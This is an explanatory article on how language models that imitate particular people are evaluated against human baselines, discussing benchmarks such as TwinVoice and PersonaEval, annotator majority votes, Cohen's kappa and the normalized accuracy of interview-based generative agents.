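# How language models that imitate particular people compare with human baselines, and what a human majority vote measures

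## What persona simulation is and how it is scored against people

In persona simulation, a language model answers or writes as a particular person or fictional character would. The person or character it imitates is the *target person*. The model works from a description or a record of the target person, such as past posts, chat messages, survey answers or an interview transcript. Sometimes it has only a few facts, such as age and occupation.

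A *digital twin* is a model that stands in for one particular real person. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) note in *Who are you?* that engineers used the term in physical design and manufacturing long before language models existed. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines a twin as a model built from one individual's real responses to answer new questions as that individual would. Li, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *How Far are LLMs from Being Our Digital Twins?*, describe a more ambitious proxy that also makes decisions and solves problems on the person's behalf.

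A looser kind of simulation doesn't imitate a particular person. Social scientists call simulated respondents "silicon samples", and Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) note in *Twin-2K-500* that researchers can create them from demographic facts alone or from hypothetical life stories. A simulated 45-year-old nurse from Ohio corresponds to no real person, so none of her individual answers can be right or wrong. Researchers can only check whether a group of such respondents answers like a group of people. A digital twin imitates a particular person, so researchers can compare its answers with that person's one by one.

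The proposed uses depend on how good the copy is. *PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) describes a designer of a healthcare assistant who wants to know whether users would accept their mental-health information going to relatives or government agencies. Asking real users is slow and expensive, and simulated users could give a first answer. Toubia and colleagues suggest pilot experiments and product tests, and Wellyanto and colleagues suggest an agent that answers a person's email in that person's voice.

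Most developers set up a simulation by prompting. They paste the record into the model's input and instruct the model to imitate the record's author. Others let the model search the person's stored messages for relevant ones before it replies, or they fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples to change its weights. All of these methods can be scored the same way.

### One test item

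*TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives this case, translated from a Chinese microblogging site. The target person had earlier posted about a television drama, "I watched this show for Huang Zitao, I think his acting is great." Someone else then posts about a drama's finale, in which a character returns to the seaside house where he lived in hard times. Which of these replies did the target person write?

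- A. That house by the sea made me cry, I will miss this show.
- B. I watched it for Liu Tao, her acting is really getting better and better.
- C. Finally over! The last ten episodes dragged.
- D. Does anyone know where they filmed the house?

The real reply is B. (A, C and D are made up for illustration.) All four would make sense under the post, and only the person's history favours B. In it, they follow a show because of one performer and then praise that performer's acting. A reader who skipped the history could only guess or pick the reply that seemed most natural.

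The wrong options are *distractors*, and the difficulty of an item depends heavily on where they come from. For microblog items like this one, Du and colleagues use real replies that other users wrote to similar posts. For characters in novels, a language model writes lines that other characters in the same book might say in the scene. For private messages, the paper describes the distractors as real replies from similar conversations in one place and as replies generated by GPT-5 in another. An off-topic distractor makes the right answer obvious. If a distractor is too close to the target person's habits, that person could just as well have written it, and a sensible reader who chooses it is marked wrong.

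### Choosing a reply and writing one

In the choosing task, the model receives the history, the new post and the four options in shuffled order, and returns the letter of its choice. The score is accuracy, the share of items on which the model picks the real reply. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time on average, so 25% is the baseline for judging any score.

In the survey version of the same task, the model has to pick the answer that the target person gave to a question, so the chance level depends on the number of possible answers. Exact matches are too much to expect on a scale of 0 to 100, so Flemings and Annavaram count a prediction as correct if it is within 15 points of the real answer. The same rule, 15% of the scale's range, requires an exact match on their four- and five-point scales. Li and colleagues apply the idea to behavior. The model reads a person's profile and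 history and repeatedly infers what the person does next along a chain of events.

In the writing task, the model reads the history and the post and writes its own reply instead of choosing from options. The reply will almost never match the target person's exact words, so someone has to judge how close it came. The judge is often another language model, which works in one of two formats.

One format is a ranking, which Du and colleagues describe in two slightly different ways. In the main text, the judge sees the model's reply among the distractors and picks the candidate most consistent with the target person. The model scores if the judge picks its reply, so the reply only has to be more in character than three other people's lines. In one of the prompts in the appendix, the judge reads the model's reply and decides which of the four original options it most resembles. The model presumably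 scores if the judge picks the real one, which requires its reply to resemble what the target person wrote on that occasion. A random pick succeeds one time in four under either procedure.

The other format is a rating from 1 to 5. The judge compares the model's reply with the real one on opinion, on logic and facts, and on style. A 5 means that the reply could replace the real one. A 4 allows small differences in style, and a 3 means that the opinion is the same but detail or style is lost. A 2 means a major failure on at least one of the three criteria, and a 1 means that the reply is irrelevant or contradicts the original. This standard is demanding because a person could respond to a given post in many ways, and a reply they might easily have written, but didn't, can still get a low mark. A rating also has no obvious chance level, so a 2 is harder to interpret than an accuracy of 50%.

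Humans can also judge the replies. Strangers can tell whether a reply sounds human, but only someone who knows the target person can tell whether it sounds like her. *Individual Turing Test* (2026) shows the target person's real and simulated replies to both strangers and acquaintances. Wellyanto and colleagues use a game in which an interrogator who knows the target person chats at the same time with her and an impersonator, either a friend or a machine, and has to say which is which.

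### The human reference points

Chance marks the bottom of the scale, but a good score is much harder to define because nobody knows in advance how much a handful of old posts reveals about the next one. So researchers give the same items to people. An *annotator* is a person who reads the target person's record and does the same task as the model. In the study by Du and colleagues, annotators work from the same instructions as the model, plus advice to ask themselves what they would choose if they were this user.

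Annotators yield three different figures, which are easy to confuse. *Human mean accuracy* is the average of the annotators' individual accuracies. *Majority-vote accuracy* is how often the answer that most annotators choose is the target person's real one. *Inter-annotator agreement* is how often annotators give the same answer as each other, right or wrong. Some invented answers from three annotators show how the figures come apart:

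| Item | Real reply | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B | D | B (right) |
| 2 | A | C | C | C | C (wrong) |
| 3 | D | D | A | D | D (right) |
| 4 | C | C | C | B | C (right) |

The annotators' individual accuracies are 75%, 50% and 25%, so human mean accuracy is 50%. The majority vote is right on three of the four items, so majority-vote accuracy is 75%. Pairwise agreement is 50%, because the three annotators form three pairs on each item, twelve in all, and six of those pairs agree. Three of the six agreeing pairs come from item 2, where all three annotators gave the same wrong answer.

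*Retest accuracy* measures how well people reproduce their own earlier answers when researchers ask them the same questions again. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had participants retake the surveys and experiments after two weeks because people's answers are unstable: respondents are unsure, measurement is imperfect, and views change. If someone answers "agree" today and "neutral" two weeks later, a model that predicted "neutral" for today's answer was wrong, but perhaps not about a lasting view.

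For questions with numerical answers, Toubia and colleagues calculate retest accuracy as 1 minus the distance between the two answers divided by the range of the scale. A person who chooses 5 on a seven-point scale and later chooses 6 has moved one step out of a possible six, and scores 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. A yes-or-no question scores 1 for the same answer and 0 for a different one. Because researchers must question the same people twice, the method suits surveys and experiments better than collections of old posts.

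Human mean accuracy, majority-vote accuracy and inter-annotator agreement all come from strangers who, like the model, have to infer the target person's answers from a record. Retest accuracy comes from the target person, who answers the survey a second time and is reporting on themselves. The term "human baseline" covers both, and a model could do well against one and badly against the other.

### Two meanings of "majority"

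The word "majority" causes similar confusion. In a majority vote of annotators, several people read one target person's record and pool their guesses about one item. The result is a prediction about that person and may be quite different for the next.

Elsewhere the majority is a whole population. Suppose that 60 out of 100 respondents answer "agree" to a survey question. A researcher who predicts "agree" for all 100 will be right 60 times without having read a word about any of them. Park and colleagues use the most common answer in their sample in this way, and Flemings and Annavaram include what they call a majority-class predictor, which gives every user the most frequent answer. (For numerical answers, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, use the average instead, the item-mean baseline.)

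Such a prediction needs a question that many people have answered, so it works for surveys but has no obvious counterpart for a reply that one user wrote under one post. The prediction also shows why comparing a model with chance can make the model look better than it is. In the example above, with five answer options, a score of 60% is three times what random guessing would achieve, yet it requires no knowledge of any individual.

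### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement between annotators has a weakness of its own. Two people who pick at random among four options will still agree on about a quarter of the items. Statisticians correct for this with *Cohen's kappa*:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

The numerator of kappa is the agreement that two raters reach beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have reached beyond chance. *Measuring agreement among several raters* describes kappa as the proportion of agreement that remains after removing chance agreement. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means the raters agree less often than they would by chance.

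Suppose that two annotators give the same answer on 77 of 100 four-option items, and that chance agreement is 25%. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{0.77 - 0.25}{1 - 0.25} = \frac{0.52}{0.75} \approx 0.69$$

Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find kappa easier to understand in terms of disagreement. The two annotators disagree on 23% of the items, and would disagree on 75% if they guessed at random. A kappa of 0.69 means that they disagree about 31% as often as they would by guessing (23/75). Kappa is not the share of items they agree on, which is 77% here, or the share they label correctly.

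The 25% in this calculation assumes that each annotator is equally likely to choose any of the four letters. Cohen's own definition instead calculates chance agreement from the share of items on which each annotator chose each option, multiplying the two annotators' shares for each option and adding the products. If both annotators chose A on 40 items and B, C and D on 20 each, chance agreement would be 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.28, and kappa would fall to 0.68. The version with a fixed 25% is strictly called free-marginal kappa, but the two should give nearly the same result when the options are shuffled.

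With three or more annotators, researchers can define agreement in several ways, such as requiring all of them to agree or only a majority. The most common approach, according to Vanbelle and colleagues, is to average agreement over all pairs. Researchers can also substitute the model for one annotator and calculate kappa between the model and a human. This shows whether the model picks the same options as a human reader, not whether either of them picks the real reply.

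Researchers and readers draw three conclusions from these comparisons. One is that models fall short of people, because annotators given the same record find the target person's real answer more often. Another is that models are already close to people, because the gap is small compared with the number of items annotators get wrong. The third is that annotators are the wrong comparison, and that a simulation has to come close to the target person's own repeated answers and beat a prediction that is the same for everybody.

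## The case that models fall short of human annotators

If human readers pick the right reply more often than a model given the same history, the model's errors are harder to attribute to the impossibility of guessing what the target person would write under a particular post. The readers have never met that person, so their advantage must come from making better use of the history or from knowing more about how people talk.

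Two benchmarks from 2025 measured how models compare with people. Du and colleagues built TwinVoice, in which models and people guess which reply a target person wrote. In *PersonaEval*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead showed a line of dialogue and asked which of several characters had spoken it.

### Three kinds of writing

For the social setting of TwinVoice, Du and colleagues took 2,000 users of a Chinese microblogging site from PChatbot, a public dataset of posts and replies. The interpersonal setting has 2,500 tasks made from Telegram messages in English, Spanish, Portuguese and Russian. The narrative setting has 1,187 speeches by characters in English novels. Du and colleagues chose fiction because long records of real people's lives are hard to get and raise privacy problems.

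From the microblog data, they first dropped people whose replies were very short on average and the fifth of people with the least varied vocabulary. They also rejected sets of options in which two replies meant nearly the same thing. The cut-off was 0.95 on a scale where 1 means identical, so fairly similar options could stay. From the Telegram data, they removed near-duplicates and messages of fewer than five tokens (words or pieces of words). They then kept only the top tenth by TF-IDF, a score that is high when a text uses words that are rare elsewhere.

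Some filtering of this kind is fair, because nobody can recognise a person from messages that only say "haha". But it leaves a benchmark of people who are easier to recognise than most, and the TF-IDF step may have made the Telegram items easier still, because unusual words help identify their author.

The novels are easier for a different reason. A language model wrote their distractors from the traits, goals and past lines of three other characters, one line for each, with instructions not to imitate the target character. These distractors are therefore different on purpose, whereas a microblog distractor comes from a stranger who may happen to sound exactly like the target person. A model could perhaps also tell the novelist's line from the three machine-written ones without knowing anything about the character. And a well-known novel may well have been in the model's training data.

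### The scores on the full benchmark

Du and colleagues tested seven models. The table shows the percentage of items that each of four models got right. In the last column, the models wrote their own replies, and the score is the percentage that a judge matched to the target person. Guessing would score 25% in every column.

| Model | Social | Interpersonal | Narrative | Average, multiple choice | Average, written replies |
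|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 34.9 | 41.2 | 66.3 | 47.5 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42.6 | 70.0 | 81.0 | 64.5 | 45.1 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 46.9 | 77.4 | 89.4 | 71.2 | 48.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.9 | 84.4 | 90.2 | 76.2 | 47.9 |

The novels considerably raise the averages of 71% and 76%. In the social setting, where the model must pick out one microblogger's reply from four replies by real people, GPT-5-Chat was wrong more often than right, and Claude Sonnet 4 was right only slightly more than half the time. Newer models have also gained least in this setting. Between GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-5-Chat, accuracy rose by only 12 points on microblog replies, compared with 23 on novels and 36 on Telegram messages.

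That may be because the models are bad at noticing what is distinctive about a person, or because the old posts don't contain enough information. The full-set scores don't show which explanation is right, which is why the human comparison matters so much.

The written replies were worse. The judge, GPT-5, matched 48.5% of GPT-5-Chat's replies to the target person, and no model did better. On the 1-to-5 rating, where a 2 means a major failure in opinion, logic or style, GPT-5-Chat averaged 2.13 and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 2.12. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much weaker model released years earlier, averaged 2.03, only a tenth of a point below GPT-5-Chat.

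I would be careful with the ratings, however, because they rank the settings in a strange order. Microblog replies, the hardest to pick out in the multiple-choice task, got the highest ratings (2.73 for GPT-5-Chat), and Telegram replies got the lowest (1.63). This may be because most people who reply to a post about a popular actress write something enthusiastic, so a model that does the same will match the real reply's opinion without capturing anything specific to the person. A reply in a private chat may depend on plans or events that aren't in the record.

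Du and colleagues also compared the replies without a judge. BLEU-1, which is roughly the share of words in the model's reply that also occur in the real one, averaged about 19% at best. BERTScore, which compares the texts by meaning, averaged 76.9 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 76.2 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Since BERTScore barely differs between those two models, it is unlikely to show whether a reply sounds like one person or another.

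The judge seems usable. Three expert annotators repeated its work on 50 items in each format. On the ranking task, Cohen's kappa was 0.646 between the judge and the annotators, and 0.673 among the annotators. For the ratings, Du and colleagues used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two raters put the replies in the same order. It was 0.591 between the judge and the annotators, and 0.605 among the annotators. So the judge and the annotators disagreed a fair amount, but only about as much as the annotators disagreed with each other.

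Another concern is that GPT-5 judged GPT-5-Chat. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier findings that model judges favour text from their own model family. GPT-5-Chat trailed Claude Sonnet 4 by five points in multiple choice and then led it on written replies, but the lead of 0.6 points is too small to support a conclusion.

TwinVoice didn't have people write replies, which is the larger gap in its evidence. The low scores measure how far a model's reply is from the real person's, and a human imitating that person from the same record might be just as far off. TwinVoice therefore provides no direct evidence that models are worse than people at writing these replies.

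### Fifty posts and three annotators

The direct comparison covers only the multiple-choice task in the social setting. Du and colleagues gave 50 items to three expert annotators and compared their choices with those of GPT-5:

| | Accuracy | Items right out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.60 | 30 |
| Human mean | 0.64 | 32 |
| Majority vote | 0.66 | 33 |

Kappa was 0.634 between GPT-5 and the annotators and 0.690 among the annotators. If chance agreement is 25%, GPT-5 chose the same option as an annotator on about 73% of items, while two annotators chose the same option on about 77%. The annotators were also right more often than GPT-5.

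This is the most relevant result in TwinVoice for the view that models fall short. GPT-5 came last on every figure, even though the annotators had the same history, post and four options. The items are about real people, and no language model wrote the wrong answers or judged the result.

The differences between GPT-5 and the human annotators are small, though, and Du and colleagues compared the annotators with only that model. Claude Sonnet 4 scored seven points higher than GPT-5-Chat on the full social set, which is more than the six points between GPT-5 and the majority vote, so it might have matched or passed the annotators if it had been included. The comparison also used only fifty items. GPT-5 scored 60% on them, well above the 46.9% that GPT-5-Chat scored on the full social set, so this sample may have been easy.

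In their October 2025 abstract, Du and colleagues wrote that the average performance of models remains "considerably below the human baseline," which is hard to reconcile with their own figures. GPT-5-Chat averaged 71.2% over all three settings, which is higher than the annotators' 66%, and the two numbers can't be compared anyway because the annotators saw only the hardest setting. Du and colleagues described their measurements much more accurately in their discussion of the 50 items, where they wrote that the best models "approach human reliability" but still trail the annotators' pooled judgment.

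Du and colleagues dropped the sentence about the human baseline from the abstract of the later version, published in *Findings of ACL 2026*. There they credit models with "moderate accuracy" and name the capabilities in which models are weak. The abstract on their project page also omits the human baseline. Anyone who quotes TwinVoice as proof that models are far behind people is therefore relying on a sentence from the 2025 abstract.

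Du and colleagues ran the models between June and September 2025, and a model from late 2026 might do much better.

### Which items the models found hardest

A single accuracy figure doesn't tell a developer what to fix. Du and colleagues therefore sorted the items by the capability that a model would need to reproduce the real reply. They distinguish six, and illustrate them with translated microblog posts:

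| Capability | What the real reply contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion consistency | An opinion the person has stated before | Praise for a performer's acting, from someone who chooses dramas by performer |
| Memory recall | A reference that outsiders would not understand | A private nickname in a reply about LEGO |
| Logical reasoning | A claim with a reason, from someone who tends to give reasons | A narrow river channel as evidence about how an accident on the ice happened |
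| Lexical fidelity | A personal catchphrase | The same exclamation, roughly "OMG", in old and new replies |
| Persona tone | A habitual tone that is not literal, such as sarcasm | A joke about a nosebleed, from someone who earlier joked that listening had made their ears pregnant |
| Syntactic style | A habitual sentence shape | Breathless strings of short exclamations |

The score for each capability is the average of the models' results on the multiple-choice, ranking and rating tasks. Models did best on lexical fidelity and opinion consistency, which is perhaps unsurprising, since the record contains catchphrases and known opinions that they can copy. The better models were better at all six capabilities, and no single skill explained their lead.

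It is less clear which capabilities were weakest, because the paper gives three different pairs. All three include memory recall. The other capability is persona tone in the results section and syntactic style in the abstract, as well as in the abstracts of the ACL version and the project page. In the conclusion, it is "opinion stability", although opinion consistency was among the strongest capabilities a few pages earlier.

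Even that finding depends on how GPT-5 labelled the items. It had to name one main capability for every item, even when the evidence was weak, and it also marked each of the six capabilities as present or absent under stricter definitions. Its instructions recommended memory recall as the default for very short replies that depend on context, and either memory recall or syntactic style for very generic ones.

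Suppose a target person replied "Same here!" to a friend's post. The reply contains nothing personal, so anyone would find it hard to pick out. GPT-5 still had to choose a main capability for it, and the instructions steered it towards memory recall. If the averages use these forced labels, part of the apparent weakness in memory comes from replies that have nothing to do with memory. The stricter labels should be less affected.

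The capability results show where models did badly, but not whether people would have done better, because Du and colleagues report the human score only as a total. If people did well on the memory items and models did not, the models would have a real weakness in using what they have read. Even if the human score were broken down by capability, each result would rest on only about eight items, since there were 50 items and six capabilities.

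### Naming the speaker

The evidence for a large gap comes from Zhou and colleagues. Researchers who build role-playing models often have another language model grade the performance, as GPT-5 does in TwinVoice, and Zhou and colleagues doubted that these graders were good enough. They argue that a judge that can't tell which character is speaking isn't qualified to grade how well a model plays that character.

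Their test, PersonaEval, shows a model two consecutive turns of a conversation and names only the first speaker. The model also reads a profile of each candidate for the second speaker, usually four in all, and gives each candidate a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. Its answer is correct if the true speaker gets the highest probability. TwinVoice reverses this task by presenting one person and four possible replies. Both tasks require a reader to connect a way of talking with a description or record of somebody.

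The benchmark has 28,565 items in three parts:

- 26,208 come from 771 English novels.
- 1,658 come from Chinese screenplays.
- 699 come from a video series by the magazine *Wired*, in which an expert explains a subject to a child, a teenager, a college student, a graduate student and another expert. The model has to work out which of the five levels fits the dialogue.

For the novels and screenplays, Zhou and colleagues chose the wrong candidates by similarity. They used three programs to compare the true speaker's profile with every other profile and took the closest match from each, so the candidates tend to have similar backgrounds. They also removed replies shorter than 25 tokens, because a reply such as "Exactly" could come from anybody. Finally, they removed every item on which a strong model, Qwen-max, gave the true speaker more than 50%. This cut more than 110,000 items down to the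 final set and made the benchmark much harder for models than ordinary dialogue would be.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named the right speaker 68.8% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 reached 64.8%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 62.0%, GPT-4o 40.9% and GPT-3.5-Turbo 33.4%. The true speaker was among Gemini's first two choices on 92.6% of items, so when its first choice was wrong, its second was usually right.

Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem step by step before answering, tended to do better. The clearest comparison is between two 32-billion-parameter models from the same developer. QwQ-32B, trained by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, scored 54.0%, while the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B scored 37.7%. Another version of Qwen2.5, trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's output, scored only 41.4%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the task requires reasoning that a model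 has developed in its own training.

Twenty volunteers, ten undergraduates and ten PhD students, then answered 50 of the items with no time limit. They could use translation tools but not language models. They averaged 90.8%, and the lowest individual score was 82%.

Zhou and colleagues picked the 50 items from those that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong with high confidence. They regard this as a handicap for the humans, who would presumably have done even better on a random sample. Because of this selection, the 22-point difference between Gemini and the volunteers compares scores on two different sets of items and is not a measured gap. I find it more telling that people were right nine times out of ten on items where a good model was confidently wrong, which shows that the text of those items did contain the answer.

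English novels supplied 45 of the 50 items behind the human score. By my count from the individual results, the volunteers were right on 93% of those. On the three screenplay items they were right only 60% of the time, about the same as Gemini's 60.3% on all the screenplay items. Three items are far too few for a conclusion about Chinese drama, but the lower score on them is a reason not to apply the overall human score of 90.8% to every kind of dialogue.

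The volunteers' 91% is also far above the annotators' average of 64% in TwinVoice. Novelists write dialogue so that readers can follow who is speaking, and the surrounding lines help, whereas people commenting on a stranger's post have no reason to make themselves identifiable. PersonaEval is therefore good evidence that models miss clues that people catch, but its text is unusually rich in clues. It also contains no records of private individuals, and a reader who knows the Harry Potter books has years of familiarity with the target character.

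### Harry, Ron and Hermione

One example that Zhou and colleagues discuss is from *Harry Potter and the Half-Blood Prince*. Harry is frustrated and wants to know what his schoolmate Malfoy is up to. He insists that he isn't imagining things, because he has overheard Malfoy talking to Snape, a teacher. He thinks, "Why doesn't Ron understand how important this is?" The unknown speaker thinks about being careful not to dismiss Harry's concerns, then points out that more than one person at a time can be plotting something, and adds, "You're getting a bit obsessed with Malfoy, Harry." The candidates for the speaker are Hermione Granger, Ginny Weasley, Ron Weasley and Harry himself.

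The answer is Ron. Zhou and colleagues explain that Harry is thinking about Ron's failure to understand and the reply is addressed to Harry, so Ron must be replying. A June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned 75% to Hermione, 15% to Ginny and 10% to Ron. Its stated reasons were that the cautious, logical reply suited Hermione and that Ron was usually more impulsive.

Zhou and colleagues suspect that this is typical. They think models match the style of a line to the character who usually talks that way, while people consider what the speaker is trying to do and how the two speakers relate to each other. In this exchange, Harry is annoyed that Ron doesn't take him seriously, and the next speaker treats him the same way.

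I think they overstate how easy this example is when they call its conclusion unambiguous. Harry could be annoyed with Ron while talking to Hermione, and a human reader who remembered Hermione as the sensible one might make Gemini's mistake. Two of their other examples are better.

In a passage from *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire*, an unidentified speaker wonders whether the foreign students are planning a dramatic entrance, and quotes something that "Mr. Weasley" said at a sports event. Claude 3.7 Sonnet put the probability that the speaker was Ron Weasley at 85%, reasoning that Ron would naturally quote his father and that the casual tone suited him. But the speaker is Harry, and Ron would have called his father "Dad". A reader can rule out Ron without knowing the plot, just by knowing how people refer to their parents.

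The other example is from *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*. Huckleberry Finn suggests leaving town and addresses Tom by name. Someone answers that an innocent man will hang if they don't speak up. GPT-4o assigned a 60% probability to Huck as the speaker of this answer and 30% to Tom. Its explanation was that Huck had witnessed the crime and cared about justice. That may all be true, but Huck had made the suggestion being answered, so the reply was not his.

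These mistakes don't all fit the contrast between style and intent. Claude cited Ron's way of speaking, but it also relied on a fact about his family and drew the wrong conclusion from it. In all three errors, the model found a candidate whose profile suited the line and gave too little weight to the situation: who was annoyed with whom, what a son calls his father, whose turn it was to speak. Zhou and colleagues use the term *pragmatic reasoning* for part of what was missing, working out what a remark means from its social setting. But their evidence is a handful of explanations that the models wrote, and a model's explanation doesn't always reliably describe how it reached its answer.

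Some of the examples also look careless. One from *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* lists "Huck Finn" and "Huckleberry Finn" as separate candidates, and both are the character who has just spoken. Another, from *A Storm of Swords*, lists Tywin Lannister twice and marks him as the correct answer, although Zhou and colleagues argue in their analysis that the speaker is his son Tyrion. That may be a misprint, but if the answer key has the same error, a model's correct answer would be marked wrong. Such errors can't have been common among the 50 items in the human study, because the volunteers averaged 91%, but the study didn't cover the more than 28,000 other items.

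### Attempts to improve the models

If models do badly because they know too little about playing roles, training on role-play should help. Zhou and colleagues could test this because ByteDance offers two versions of its Doubao models, a general one and one fine-tuned to play characters. The fine-tuning covered role knowledge, recognising identities and keeping a persona consistent, which seems like good preparation for naming a speaker.

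| Percentage correct | Novels | Screenplays | *Wired* videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-pro | 41.8 | 43.8 | 50.6 |
| Doubao-pro-character | 37.1 | 28.0 | 37.5 |
| Doubao-1.5-pro | 44.9 | 47.6 | 57.2 |
| Doubao-1.5-pro-character | 38.7 | 34.1 | 54.8 |

The character version did worse in all six comparisons, by as much as 16 points on the screenplays. The newer Doubao-1.5-pro scored higher than Doubao-pro in all three parts.

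Zhou and colleagues suggest that memorising patterns of role-play interferes with reasoning. Fine-tuning for one job often makes a model worse at others, so another possible explanation is that training a model to chat in character made it worse at reading a long instruction and filling in a table of probabilities. In an extreme case, CoSER-Llama3.1-8B, which was fine-tuned on the same collection of novels that supplied the literary items, could not follow the instructions well enough to produce usable answers. The experiment shows that these particular models are poor at judging who is speaking, but not that they play characters badly or that no kind of training would help.

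Worked examples in the prompt raised scores on the novels. One example raised Qwen-max from 35.9% to 44.2%, and three raised it to 46.3%, with no further gain from five. DeepSeek-V3 went from 43.3% with no examples to 54.1% with five. Gains this large from a few examples suggest that part of the original deficit came from misinterpreting the task. Both models still scored far below Gemini, which reached 69.5% on the novels without any examples.

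Finally, Zhou and colleagues tried a majority vote. They had the same model answer each question three or five times, then took the most common answer or a weighted average of the answers. This method, called *self-consistency*, often helps with mathematics problems, where a model may make a mistake in one attempt and not in the next. It barely helped here, probably because the model tended to repeat its errors. If a model takes a cautious line to be Hermione's, it will probably do so again on the second and third attempts, and the majority answer will still be Hermione.

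## The case that models already come close to people

Researchers who think models are already close to people start from results like those in TwinVoice, where annotators got about a third of the items wrong. That is not a hard standard for a model to approach. People are hard to read, even for other people, and they contradict themselves when asked the same question twice. On this view, a model should have to match human performance, not be perfect. *Synthetic Personalities* adds the practical argument that no set of inputs captures a whole person, so a digital twin only has to be close enough to be useful.

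TwinVoice itself partly supports this view, since GPT-5 agreed with the annotators nearly as often as they agreed with each other. But the figure later papers keep repeating, 85%, comes from a study of survey answers.

### Two hours of interview per person

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, recruited 1,052 Americans whose mix of ages, races, regions and political views roughly matched the country's. Each participant spent two hours talking to an AI interviewer, which followed a script that sociologists had written for another project and made up its own follow-up questions. The interviewer first asked for the participant's life story and later asked about work, neighbourhood, voting and the police.

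Park and colleagues pasted the whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a prompt and instructed GPT-4o to imitate the speaker. They called the result a *generative agent*.

After the interview, the participants answered 177 multiple-choice questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again, and 81.25% of their answers matched the earlier ones. The agents matched 68.85% of the participants' first answers. Park and colleagues divided one figure by the other to get *normalized accuracy*:

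$$\text{normalized accuracy} = \frac{\text{agent's accuracy}}{\text{participant's retest accuracy}} = \frac{68.85}{81.25} \approx 0.85$$

In terms of questions, the typical participant repeated about 144 of 177 answers, and the typical agent got about 122 right.

The interview helped. Agents given only a participant's age, gender, race and political ideology reached 0.71, and agents given a paragraph the participant had written about themselves reached 0.70. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of the transcript, the score was still 0.79. Agents given a bulleted summary of the interview reached 0.83, so they were mostly using what people had said, not how they said it.

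On five economic games, in which participants decided how much money to share or contribute, the interview agents predicted those decisions no more closely than agents given only demographic facts.

### How to read the 85%

*Identity from the Outside* (2026), a proposal for testing AI copies of personalities, notes that the 85% figure describes answers to questionnaires and is not the share of answers the agents got right. The figure doesn't show that an agent could hold a conversation that a judge would take for the real person's.

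Dividing a model's accuracy by a person's retest accuracy adjusts for the person's inconsistency, but a model can exceed retest accuracy. Suppose a woman is unsure about a yes-or-no question and says yes 80% of the time. If she answers twice, her answers will match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A model that always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time, so its normalized accuracy is 0.80/0.68, or about 1.18. It scores above 1 because it always predicts her more likely answer, while her own answers vary. So 1 isn't the highest possible score, and an agent at 0.85 may be more than 0.15 below the maximum.

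Park and colleagues also set the agents a demanding test by repeating the survey after only two weeks. For 131 of the questions, they compared their participants' consistency with other researchers' estimates of reliability from surveys two years apart, and their participants were more consistent on 108. If they had waited two years, retest accuracy would probably have been lower, and the same agents would have looked better.

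Random guessing also gets a normalized accuracy above zero. The 2024 paper estimates that a guesser would get 27% of answers right, which is one divided by 3.70, the average number of answer options. This estimate is too low because the number of options varies between questions. For example, on a two-option question and a ten-option question, a guesser is right 30% of the time on average, but dividing one by the average of six options gives only one in six. When Park and colleagues later simulated a random guesser on 150 of the questions, it got 35% right, a normalized accuracy of about 0.44.

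### The same interviews with a newer model

In late 2026 Park and colleagues revised the study heavily and renamed it *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They dropped 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions, leaving 150, and reran the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5. The table gives the percentage of answers each model got right, with normalized accuracy in brackets. The participants' own retest accuracy on these questions was 79.5%.

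| What the model knew | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 56.2 (0.71) | 60.4 (0.77) |
| Interview | 65.6 (0.83) | 69.4 (0.88) |
| Other survey answers | 64.9 (0.82) | 69.3 (0.88) |
| Other survey answers and interview | 68.3 (0.86) | 72.8 (0.92) |

The best result is now 92% of retest accuracy, which is the strongest evidence for this view. It is less clear that the newer model, Opus 5.5, captures individual differences better than GPT-4o. It gained about four points over GPT-4o whether it had the interview or only demographic facts, and the interview added about nine points with either model. In a trial on 64 participants, accuracy was the same at medium and maximum reasoning effort.

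Some of the models' accuracy comes from finding answers already in the transcripts. Opus 5.5 read the transcripts of 200 participants and judged that they had stated the answer to 10.5% of the survey questions outright, and had stated or implied it for 41%. A man who mentions that he has been on disability for 17 years has in effect answered whether he has a supervisor at work. Using such information is legitimate, and a human reader would do the same. But participants stated or implied their answers much more often for facts about their lives than for political attitudes, where they did so for only about a quarter of the questions.

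The revision also weakens Park and colleagues' original conclusion that interviews were a more effective source than survey answers. Agents built from interviews did better in 2024, but with Opus 5.5 the two are practically equal. The comparisons aren't identical, because in 2024 the model was given no answers from the same category as the question, while in the later GSS runs it was given all answers except those to the questions it was answering. Still, a researcher who already has a long survey may not need a two-hour interview.

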